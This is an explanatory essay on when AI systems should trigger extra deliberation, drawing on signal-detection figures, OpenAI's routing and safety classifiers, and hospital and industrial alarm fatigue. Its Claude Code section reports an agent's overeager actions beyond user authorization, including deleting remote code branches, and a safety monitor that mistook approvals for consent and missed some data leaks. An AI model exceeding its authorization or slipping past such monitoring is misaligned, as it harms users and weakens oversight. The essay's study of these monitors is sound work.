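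The designer can also vary the costs along with the probability, as Böttcher and Felder do when they map which test is best for each combination of disease probability and treatment cost-benefit ratio. For a message with a 1 percent probability, deliberation is worthwhile whenever a missed case costs more than 100, so the panel members who put that cost at 200 and 1,500 would both choose to deliberate.

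### How much depends on the quality of the score

The scores limit how much benefit even the best threshold can provide. The next table uses the same costs and base rate as the example, and the best threshold for each trigger.

| d′ | Area under the ROC curve | Threshold score | Hits | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 2.11 | 133 | 17,300 | 9,200 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.81 | 577 | 35,400 | 79,400 |
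| 3 | 0.98 | 2.04 | 832 | 20,800 | 144,800 |

A perfect score would bring a benefit of 199,000. Many developers would accept the weakest trigger's area under the curve, yet that trigger delivers less than 5 percent of the possible benefit.

Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, found a similar dependence in an experiment with the computer game Doom. Small, fast models chose the player's next command from a list, and a larger reasoning model could replace their choices. Bailo gave the reasoning model the 30 percent of decisions about which each fast model was least confident, and compared the result with handing over a random 30 percent. The comparison covered nine fast models not trained on the game, each with the commands listed in two orders. The better a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, the more it gained from handing over its least confident decisions instead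 of random ones (rank correlation 0.87).

One fast model agreed with the reference answers 56 percent of the time, and the area under the curve for its confidence was 0.89. Handing over its least confident decisions raised accuracy to 75 percent, almost as high as handing over its actual mistakes would have. Another model was slightly more accurate alone, at 60 percent, but its area under the curve was only 0.61. Handing over its least confident decisions raised accuracy to 62 percent, no better than handing over decisions at random. A designer who chose between the two models by accuracy alone would have picked the wrong one. Good calibration did not ensure a high area under the curve either, as the two best-calibrated of the nine models had areas of only about 0.7.

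The best model's gain was smaller under stricter tests. When Bailo chose the model and the share of decisions on some games and measured the gain on others, the gain over random selection was 13 percentage points, and 8 points with the commands in shuffled order. With shuffled commands, the combination seemed to do slightly worse than using the reasoning model for every decision, although the difference was within the margin of error. The reason to select decisions is therefore to save deliberation, since the experiment gives little reason to expect better answers than deliberating every time.

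The area also overstates how well the best model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Confidence was low in the kinds of situation that the model handled badly, such as deciding when to head for the exit, but within each kind it did no better than chance. A trigger for the medication assistant could likewise look good by separating questions about medicines from questions about recipes, yet fail to distinguish a son whose mother refuses her tablets from one whose mother cannot swallow them. The designer should therefore also calculate d′ for medication questions alone.

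Bailo's results also show why a belongs in the formula. A model trained on the game was right 86 percent of the time, and the reasoning model only 69 percent. Handing 30 percent of the trained model's decisions to the reasoning model lowered overall accuracy to 84 percent, even though the trained model's confidence was informative. A good trigger helps only if deliberation is more accurate than the fast process on the cases it receives.

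An independent researcher ran this small experiment, and a rule-based program supplied the reference answers. Every wrong command counted equally, so the results don't measure rare and serious harm. Bailo also paused the game to obtain these figures, so the reasoning model had as long as it needed. In live play, the game advanced by a median of 9 to 29 seconds before the more elaborate plans took effect, and none of the 33 games reached the exit. This kind of delay is part of c, and it can be the largest part when events continue during deliberation.

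## Screening cheaply first and reasoning second

A cheap trigger followed by expensive deliberation can cost less than either alone, as the medication assistant shows.

The next table compares three ways to handle a million messages that include 1,000 target cases. As before, the trigger has a d′ of 2, a deliberation counts as a loss of 1 and prevents a loss from harm of 200 on average in a target case, and needlessly holding a harmless message counts as a loss of 35.

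| Arrangement | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate on every message | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | −800,000 |
| Trigger alone, holding every message it flags | 17,700 | 9,100 | 8,600 |
| Trigger, then deliberation on what it flags | 115,400 | 36,000 | 79,400 |

When the trigger is used alone, each false alarm is a needless hold with a loss of 35, so the system should hold only messages with at least a 12.3 percent chance of being target cases. Only 71 of the 1,000 target cases score that high. If deliberation follows the trigger, a false alarm has a loss of 1, so the threshold can fall to 0.5 percent and the trigger catches 577 target cases.

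The table leaves out the resources used to run the trigger. If scoring a message took a thousandth of the resources of a deliberation, the net benefit in the last two rows would fall by 1,000.

### Why deliberation cannot recover a missed case

Deliberation can wrongly clear a target case that the trigger caught, but it never receives the ones that the trigger let pass. The combined rates are therefore products:

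share of target cases corrected = trigger's sensitivity × share of flagged target cases that deliberation corrects

share of ordinary cases wrongly held = trigger's false-alarm rate × share of false alarms that deliberation wrongly holds

For the medication assistant, the trigger catches 57.7 percent of target cases and deliberation correctly holds 80 percent of those, so the assistant catches 46.2 percent overall. Out of 1,000 target cases, the trigger misses 423 and deliberation loses another 115. The trigger also flags 3.5 percent of harmless messages, and deliberation wrongly holds 2 percent of those, or 0.07 percent overall. In a million messages, the trigger flags 35,400 harmless ones and the assistant wrongly holds about 700 of them.

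Even perfect deliberation could not raise the share of corrected cases above 57.7 percent. To correct 90 percent of target cases, the trigger must catch more than 90 percent of them. If the trigger and deliberation perform equally well, each needs a success rate of about 95 percent. A loose trigger makes sense because deliberation can clear a false alarm with modest extra processing, but no later step can recover a missed case.

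Deliberation's 80 percent success rate has to be measured on flagged cases. Suppose a tester measures it on all 1,000 target cases and finds that deliberation fails on 200 of them. If the trigger misses all 200, deliberation succeeds on every flagged case and the assistant corrects 57.7 percent of the target cases, but if the trigger catches all 200, the assistant corrects only 37.7 percent. The trigger and deliberation probably share some weaknesses, especially if the same model runs both, so the true figure is likely to be above the 46.2 percent that comes from multiplying the two rates. Shared weaknesses also mean that deliberation will clear fewer false alarms than its record on ordinary messages suggests, because a harmless message that misleads the trigger is more likely than others to mislead deliberation too.

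### Error rates from a coding agent

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for a two-stage check on the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, Claude Code asks permission before running a command or changing a file, but people who approve many requests stop reading them closely. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a language model decides whether to allow an action. The model first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding; otherwise the action goes ahead.

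Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. In one incident from the company's log, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted code branches from a remote server. A third test used 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders.

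| | Real actions wrongly flagged | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast stage, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The fast stage caught 93.4 percent of the overeager actions, and the full check, including reasoning, caught 83 percent. The reasoning stage therefore cleared about one in nine of the overeager actions that reached it, though that fraction is very uncertain because the test had only 52 actions. The reasoning stage is there to clear false alarms, and it cleared about 95 percent of them.

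A stricter fast stage would have been a poor substitute for the full check. Assuming equal-width bell curves, d′ is about 2.9 for the fast stage and 3.6 for the full check. If Anthropic had tightened the fast stage until it flagged only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, it would then have caught about 59 percent of the overeager ones, compared with 83 percent for the full check.

Whether the extra misses are acceptable depends on how common overeager actions are, which Anthropic does not report. Suppose they make up 1 in 1,000 actions. In a million actions, reasoning would then prevent about 80,900 needless blocks and let through 104 more overeager actions, or one for about every 780 needless blocks avoided. A designer who considers a miss more than 780 times as bad as a needless block should therefore block everything the fast stage flags. If overeager actions made up 1 in 100, this threshold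 would be about 77.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code, and approving one action does not mean approving similar ones later. The model accepted such requests and approvals as consent without checking whether they covered everything the action would affect. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The data-leak results fit this account. Users rarely say anything that could be mistaken for permission to send their secrets to a stranger, and the reasoning stage cleared only about 4 percent of the leaks that reached it.

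The medication assistant could make a similar mistake when it deliberates. Suppose the son mentions that his mother agreed to take her tablets in yoghurt last winter, when she had a sore throat. The assistant might recognize the danger of medicating someone against her will and still treat the old agreement as consent to today's tablets. But Anthropic's check covers harm and consent in computer work, and its error rates do not measure moral judgment in general.

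Anthropic calls the check a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise turn off all permission requests, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with the check where the stakes are high.

### OpenAI's checks for self-harm and biology

OpenAI also runs small, fast classifiers before a reasoning model, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The classifiers have high sensitivity and pick out content about subjects such as self-harm and biology. Safety Reasoner, an internal reasoning model, then compares that content with a written policy and sorts it into detailed categories, which help determine how the system responds.

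The classifiers only have to recognize the subject, which is easier than judging whether an answer could do harm. Selecting by subject would be wasteful for health questions but is more practical for a subject as rare as suicidal thinking. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting a useful share of such rare conversations means accepting some false positives.

Safety reasoning can still use a lot of compute, as much as 16 percent of OpenAI's total in some launches. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. The 16 percent covers all safety reasoning, including repeated checks on images and video while a model generates them, so it doesn't show how much compute goes to reviewing conversations about self-harm.

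To avoid delay, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user gets an answer, and intervenes if it finds unsafe content. This helps if the harm takes time to develop or if OpenAI can still prevent it. It would do little to protect the mother if her son had already read how to crush her tablets.

OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates for the two stages. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that Safety Reasoner scored 52.2 percent on an internal test, compared with 43.2 percent for the general reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking. The test applied several policies to each item at once and counted an item as correct only if the model got every label right. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was about 88 percent accurate on each policy would get the same score. The 52.2 percent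 is therefore not a sensitivity, and a designer cannot multiply it by the classifiers' sensitivity to get the sensitivity of the two stages combined.

More reasoning doesn't guarantee better judgments either. On a 2022 moderation test, Safety Reasoner scored 82.8 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, while two smaller reasoning models that OpenAI released publicly each scored 82.9 percent. OpenAI also warns that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform these public models. A designer should therefore test the reasoning stage on cases the trigger has flagged, because a weak reasoning stage will clear target cases and remove too few false alarms to compensate.

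The classifiers also need enough information, because Safety Reasoner cannot catch what they miss. A message may look harmless without the context of an earlier conversation. For rare, high-risk situations, OpenAI has developed safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. OpenAI describes them as context for ChatGPT's answers, but a trigger could use similar notes to detect cases it would otherwise miss.

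### ChatGPT's router and its withdrawal

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each question. Many users disliked it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI brought back an earlier model, GPT-4o, for Pro users and said it had fixed bugs in the routing.

In early September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would also send a conversation to a reasoning model when the system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate. By 28 September the company was testing the system. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router chose a model separately for each message,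 that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* describes many subscribers' complaints that the switches were hard to notice, that they could not turn them off, and that adults who paid for a particular model should get it. These complaints show that false alarms do harm beyond delay and unnecessary questions. The user also loses a model whose manner they like, and may feel that the company has overruled them. Turley's promise to identify the model on request helps only people who already suspect a switch. In August 2026, OpenAI brought the tone of its quick and reasoned answers closer together, so that a reasoned answer would feel like the same model taking more time.

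OpenAI soon stopped sending distressed users to a reasoning model. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for 3 October 2025, five days after Turley's statement, announced an update to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model. OpenAI said the updated model now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking, and that the router would send them to GPT-5 Instant to give people help sooner.

A reasoning model with the same average performance as the fast model may still correct some of its errors, because the two can fail on different conversations. If it corrected none, deliberation would be worthless at any threshold. Later that October, OpenAI reported that the updated fast model behaved as intended in 91 percent of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Suppose a reasoning model also failed on 9 percent. Deliberation would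 correct none of the fast model's failures if both models failed on the same conversations, and 91 percent of them if their failures were independent. OpenAI would need to know how much the failures overlap to decide whether to keep the reasoning stage, and neither announcement includes that figure.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for users on the free and low-cost Go plans, who then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it made the change "to maximize choice". It also told WIRED that feedback from these users showed they preferred the standard chat experience.

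The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports a less flattering explanation from WIRED's source, who said that reasoning models could take minutes to answer and that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. The Decoder suggests that cost mattered too. Soon after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. If the figures for free users were shares of messages and a reasoned answer cost ten times as much as a quick one, the average cost of answering a free user would have risen by about half.

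These explanations are compatible, since people who prefer quick answers may also leave when they have to wait. But they all concern the burden of deliberation rather than how many bad answers it prevented. Daily user numbers are a poor measure of that benefit because they leave out people like the mother.

The Decoder also notes that the withdrawal ended the special routing for signs of distress. OpenAI justified this by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests. The router had been sending those conversations to a fast model since October, so free users probably lost little reasoning about distress in December, but they did lose automatic reasoning about other difficult questions.

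Paying users kept automatic switching, which OpenAI made an optional setting in March 2026. In August, Plus and Pro users got a slider to set how much the model thinks, and free and Go users got a Think button. By late October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus and Pro users no longer had the automatic setting on the web, although the Business plan still did. The page mentions no special routing for distress. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 21 September to 30 October do not announce the router's return for free users.

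Hundreds of millions of users now decide for themselves when an AI system should deliberate, instead of a trigger deciding for them. This works reasonably well for difficult calculations, because users can usually tell that they are difficult, but it works badly for the cases the medication assistant's trigger is meant to catch. A son who thinks he is asking a simple question about yoghurt has no reason to press Think, and his mother, who has the most to lose from a quick answer, cannot press it for him.

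A change in October 2026 may make automatic deliberation easier to accept. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 can begin an answer while it continues to reason, and add to it without another prompt. This shortens the wait that reportedly drove users away in 2025, but the opening must be safe to act on by itself. The medication assistant could first tell the son that some tablets are dangerous to crush and ask why his mother isn't taking hers, and give no instructions for crushing until it has finished deliberating.

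## What hospital and plant alarms show about false alarms

At its best threshold, the medication assistant's trigger raises about 61 false alarms for every target case it catches. The calculation assumed that whoever deliberates gives the last flag as much attention as the first. People often don't, though models may differ. Hospitals and industrial plants have relied on people to answer alarms for decades, and many report *alarm fatigue*, in which people's response to alarms declines after many have needed no action.

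Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, describe a death that drew public attention to alarm fatigue in the United States in 2010. A monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

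Hospitals use two kinds of warning. A bedside monitor sounds an *alarm* when a measurement from the patient's body crosses a limit. A decision-support system shows an *alert* when a doctor's order or a patient's record matches a rule. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue for treating alarms and alerts separately because they come from different sources and call for different responses. A trigger that sends messages to human reviewers is closer to a decision-support system, but the best measurements of how quickly people respond come from bedside monitors.

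### Bedside monitors

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off more than 2.5 million alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms that warned of one of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 percent of them false.

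| Alarm | What it reports | Alarms examined | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | The heart quivers instead of pumping | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | A run of fast beats that start in the lower chambers | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause | No beat for three seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | A run of beats from the lower chambers at a moderate rate | 4,361 | 94.8% |
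| Ventricular bradycardia | A few slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 96.7% |

Overall precision was about 11 percent, but it varied widely between types of alarm. Guidelines recommend no treatment for an accelerated ventricular rhythm, and none of the 4,361 alarms for it accompanied an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The manufacturer's default for this rhythm was a silent message, but the hospital had made the alarm audible. Restoring the default would have silenced a third of the alarms that the nurses examined.

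A few patients also accounted for many of the alarms. One patient set off 45 percent of the examined alarms because the software missed heartbeats. The heart's electrical signal was weak in six of the seven recorded views, though it was usable in the seventh. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms were also false. Another patient averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days, with a heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute and an alarm limit of 130. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150.

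An alarm can also be accurate and still need no action. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, the monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia 168 times. Guidelines do not call for treatment unless an episode lasts at least 30 seconds, and only 12 did. But all 12 were life-threatening, so a nurse who had learned from the other 156 to ignore the alarm would have been wrong to ignore these.

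Drew and colleagues counted alarms. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, also measured how nurses responded, by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it was accurate and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 12.9 percent of the alarms about a patient's condition were actionable, compared with only 1 percent on an ordinary ward. Most of the intensive care alarms were accurate, however. Heart-rate alarms there were accurate 95 percent of the time but actionable 1 percent of the time.

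The same gap separates messages with moral content from target cases.

Bonafide and colleagues then timed how long nurses took to look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was already in the room. They grouped the alarms by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours (fewer than 30, 30 to 79, or at least 80). Nurses responded more slowly in each successive group, both in intensive care and on the ward.

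Alarm fatigue could explain this result, but so could the nurses' workload or the severity of the children's illnesses, which the study was too small to adjust for. A nurse might also have reasonably learned to discount one child's sensor because it slipped whenever the child kicked. The nurses knew they were being filmed, and four said this made them respond faster, so their usual responses may be slower. Even on film, the median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. A later study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), found a mean response time of more than ten minutes, with less than 1 percent of alarms actionable.

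Nobody has established how much each additional false alarm weakens people's responses. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) reports that researchers have not even agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

### Why an override is not in itself an error

When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction, the ordering system can show an alert. The doctor then either changes the order or overrides the alert. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed 17 papers in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of alerts. The rates have stayed high since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts. Masud, Cimino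 and Colicchio (2026) report in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* that clinicians at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023.

Overriding an alert is often the right decision, so these figures don't necessarily show that doctors ignore warnings. In Birmingham, only 9.7 percent of the alerts concerned the exact drug named in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70 percent of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52 percent the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. A doctor who knows that a patient has taken a drug safely has good reason to prescribe it again. Similarly, *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (Isaac, Weissman and Davis, 2009) found that clinicians were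 far less likely to accept an interaction alert if the patient had taken the drug before (odds ratio 0.03).

A doctor can also override an alert and still use its information. The reason clinicians in Birmingham selected most often, for 43 percent of overrides, was that they had noted the interaction and would take precautions. If a doctor orders the drug and then watches the patient for a rash, the alert may have helped even though the system records an override.

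However, some overrides are automatic. Doctors in Birmingham told the researchers informally that they often anticipated false alerts and selected a meaningless reason, such as the default option. They overrode 98.5 percent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9 percent of other alerts. That could mean that they were not reading the alerts, or that both kinds were equally irrelevant. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug. Their own estimate that the hospital could suppress 52 to 70 percent of the alerts assumes that patients could tolerate a drug if the records showed they had received it.

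Override rates are therefore a poor measure of whether people are paying attention. At the medication assistant's best threshold, 1.6 percent of flags are target cases, so perfect reviewers would clear 98.4 percent of flags, while reviewers who cleared every flag unread would clear 100 percent. A manager who looked only at this rate could hardly tell the two groups apart, and pressing reviewers to clear fewer flags would make the perfect reviewers less accurate.

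Interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australian hospitals suggest another reason to distrust override rates. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these doctors recognized familiar alerts from a title or colour and dismissed them without feeling fatigued. Some found such alerts useful as quick reminders. Others felt fatigued because they read the alerts and had to spend time and effort working out the right response. Using override counts to measure fatigue would wrongly identify the doctors who quickly dismissed alerts as fatigued and miss those who were fatigued from reading them.

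### Overload and desensitization

Researchers have explained alert fatigue in two main ways. *Overload* means people receive more alerts than they have time or attention to sort, so the remedy is to send fewer useless ones. *Desensitization* means people respond less to the same alert as they get used to it, so the remedy is to replace old alerts or change how they look.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders (to offer a vaccine, for instance) and about 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

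The results for reminders support the overload explanation. The acceptance rate was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. These are relative reductions, so one more reminder per visit would lower a rate of 20 percent to 14 percent. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference. Clinicians seem to have struggled with the number of reminders per visit, regardless of their total workload.

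If the additional reminders caused the lower acceptance rate, sending more could reduce the number that clinicians act on. A clinician who accepts 20 percent of three reminders acts on 0.6 per visit. With four reminders and a 14 percent rate, the same clinician acts on 0.56. The median clinician in the study already received 3.2 per visit.

But the study compared clinicians with one another and did not change how many reminders anyone received. Clinicians who got many reminders may also have had more complicated patients and less time, and the records could capture only part of this. Ancker and colleagues did not check whether individual reminders were useful. They used repeated reminders as a proxy for uninformative ones, because earlier research suggested that repeated alerts tend to be uninformative.

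Their test of desensitization was smaller. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each to see whether acceptance fell after an early peak. It fell for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. Newton and colleagues heard accounts of both processes. One doctor became more careful after a mistake but gradually went back to clicking through alerts when nothing else went wrong.

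Clinicians in New York rarely changed their minds when an alert was repeated. After overriding an alert, they overrode 88 percent of repeat reminders and 99.9 percent of repeat drug alerts for the same patient.

### Two sepsis warnings with different results

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Two warning systems for it have had very different results.

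Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold in Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays, with a sensitivity of 33 percent, a false-alarm rate of 17 percent and a precision of 12 percent. If the scores for stays with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.5. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

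Even that precision overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors had already recognized and treated many of the patients it flagged. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged stays involved patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. If we count only these as target cases, as the definition for a deliberation trigger would require, precision falls to 2.6 percent.

A later evaluation at the same university confirmed that timing was a problem. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found an area under the curve of 0.87 when they used scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 with only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to about 0.5, no better than chance, with only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Some of the model's apparent skill probably came from signs that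 doctors already suspected sepsis. A tester could make the same mistake with the medication assistant by scoring whole conversations, including messages from after the son mentioned his mother's refusal and the assistant changed its answer.

Johns Hopkins University developed the other system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). It asks clinicians to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. In a two-year study at five hospitals, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89 percent of alerts and confirmed 38 percent of those they evaluated. In *Prospective, Multi-site Study of Patient Outcomes after Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-based Early Warning System for Sepsis*, Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjusting for differences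 between patients, they found that those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, a relative reduction of 18.7 percent.

This is encouraging, but it does not establish that the alerts saved lives, because Adams and colleagues had no comparison group without alerts. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest on well-staffed shifts or for patients whose illness was easiest to recognize and treat, and statistical adjustment may not have removed these differences. The study's senior author also founded a company that markets the system. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Wong and colleagues measured predictions, while Adams and colleagues measured what happened to patients after clinicians responded.

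A randomized trial gives stronger evidence for sepsis alerts in general. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced an alert at randomly determined times on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower with the alert, after adjustment. Alerts that are often false can evidently still help if people have a clear way to respond to them. An equivalent test of a deliberation trigger would compare the final decisions, and the harm that followed them, with and without the trigger.

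### The Milford Haven explosion

In industrial plants, accurate alarms can also become unmanageable when too many arrive at once. *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (1997) reports an investigation by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, into an accident in Wales on 24 July 1994. Lightning disrupted the refinery that morning, and during the disruption the outlet valve of a distillation column stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid filled the column and overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. About five hours after the first disturbance, a corroded pipe in the flare system broke and released some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously, and repairs cost about £48 million.

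In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Most of the system's alarms had high priority, so the priorities barely helped the operators find the important ones. The screens also lacked a process overview that would have made it easy to notice more liquid entering the column than leaving it.

The disturbance set off many alarms together, and the operators needed help to see what connected them. Gradual desensitization cannot explain 11 minutes of confusion, and raising the threshold of any one alarm would not have prevented it. A deliberation trigger could also go off many times at once if a popular video recommended hiding tablets in yoghurt and thousands of people asked about it the same evening.

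### Industrial standards for alarms

The explosion influenced EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association published in 1999. The International Society of Automation followed with a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission with IEC 62682 in 2014.

The guide's limits apply to each operator. In normal operation, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major disturbance, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms, but more than 100 is definitely excessive. The San Francisco monitors produced 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about 16 an hour for a nurse with two patients, compared with the guide's acceptable rate of six an hour for a plant operator.

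ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 restrict the word "alarm" to conditions that require a timely response from the operator. If the operator has nothing to do, the system can record the event but should not raise an alarm. Plants apply this rule in a review called *rationalization*. For each proposed alarm, a team writes down the likely cause, what the operator should do, how long the operator has, and what will happen if nobody acts. If the team cannot name an action, it drops the alarm.

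The team then sets the alarm's priority based on the severity of the consequences and the time available to respond. EEMUA 191 suggests giving about 5 percent of alarms high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low. High priority can direct an operator's attention only if few alarms have it, and at Milford Haven many did.

These rules come mainly from accident investigations, surveys of plants and engineering experience. They are sensible, but no trial has established that one alarm every ten minutes is the right limit. That limit may not suit people with other jobs. Plant operators run a process between alarms, while the medication assistant's reviewers might spend all their time reading flagged messages.

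### A warning switched off over Guam

People who cannot reduce nuisance alarms may switch the warning system off. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 crashed into a hill while approaching the airport on Guam at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport had a computer system to warn air traffic controllers when an aircraft flew too low. The National Transportation Safety Board found in its report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), that the Federal Aviation Administration had disabled most of it to stop nuisance warnings. The system covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, and the change suppressed warnings in all but the outermost nautical mile.

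The board concluded that the crash happened mainly because the captain flew the approach badly and the rest of the crew failed to monitor him. It listed the disabled warning as a contributing factor. If the full system had been operating, the controller would have received a warning about a minute before impact and could have alerted the crew.

Switching the warning off stopped the false alarms but caused missed cases that nobody could see, because a disabled warning leaves no record of the flights it would have flagged. Hospitals have done something similar on a smaller scale. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a research review, describes staff who deliberately disabled or avoided some alarms because earlier experience had exhausted them. Of the 48 studies in the review that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and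 4 mixed.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Retiring irrelevant alerts is the most direct remedy for overload. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where the share of drug interaction alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93 to 86 percent after the hospital retired irrelevant ones. The rate could have fallen without the pharmacists becoming more attentive. If they originally overrode 930 of every 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86 percent. They would still benefit from having 500 fewer interruptions.

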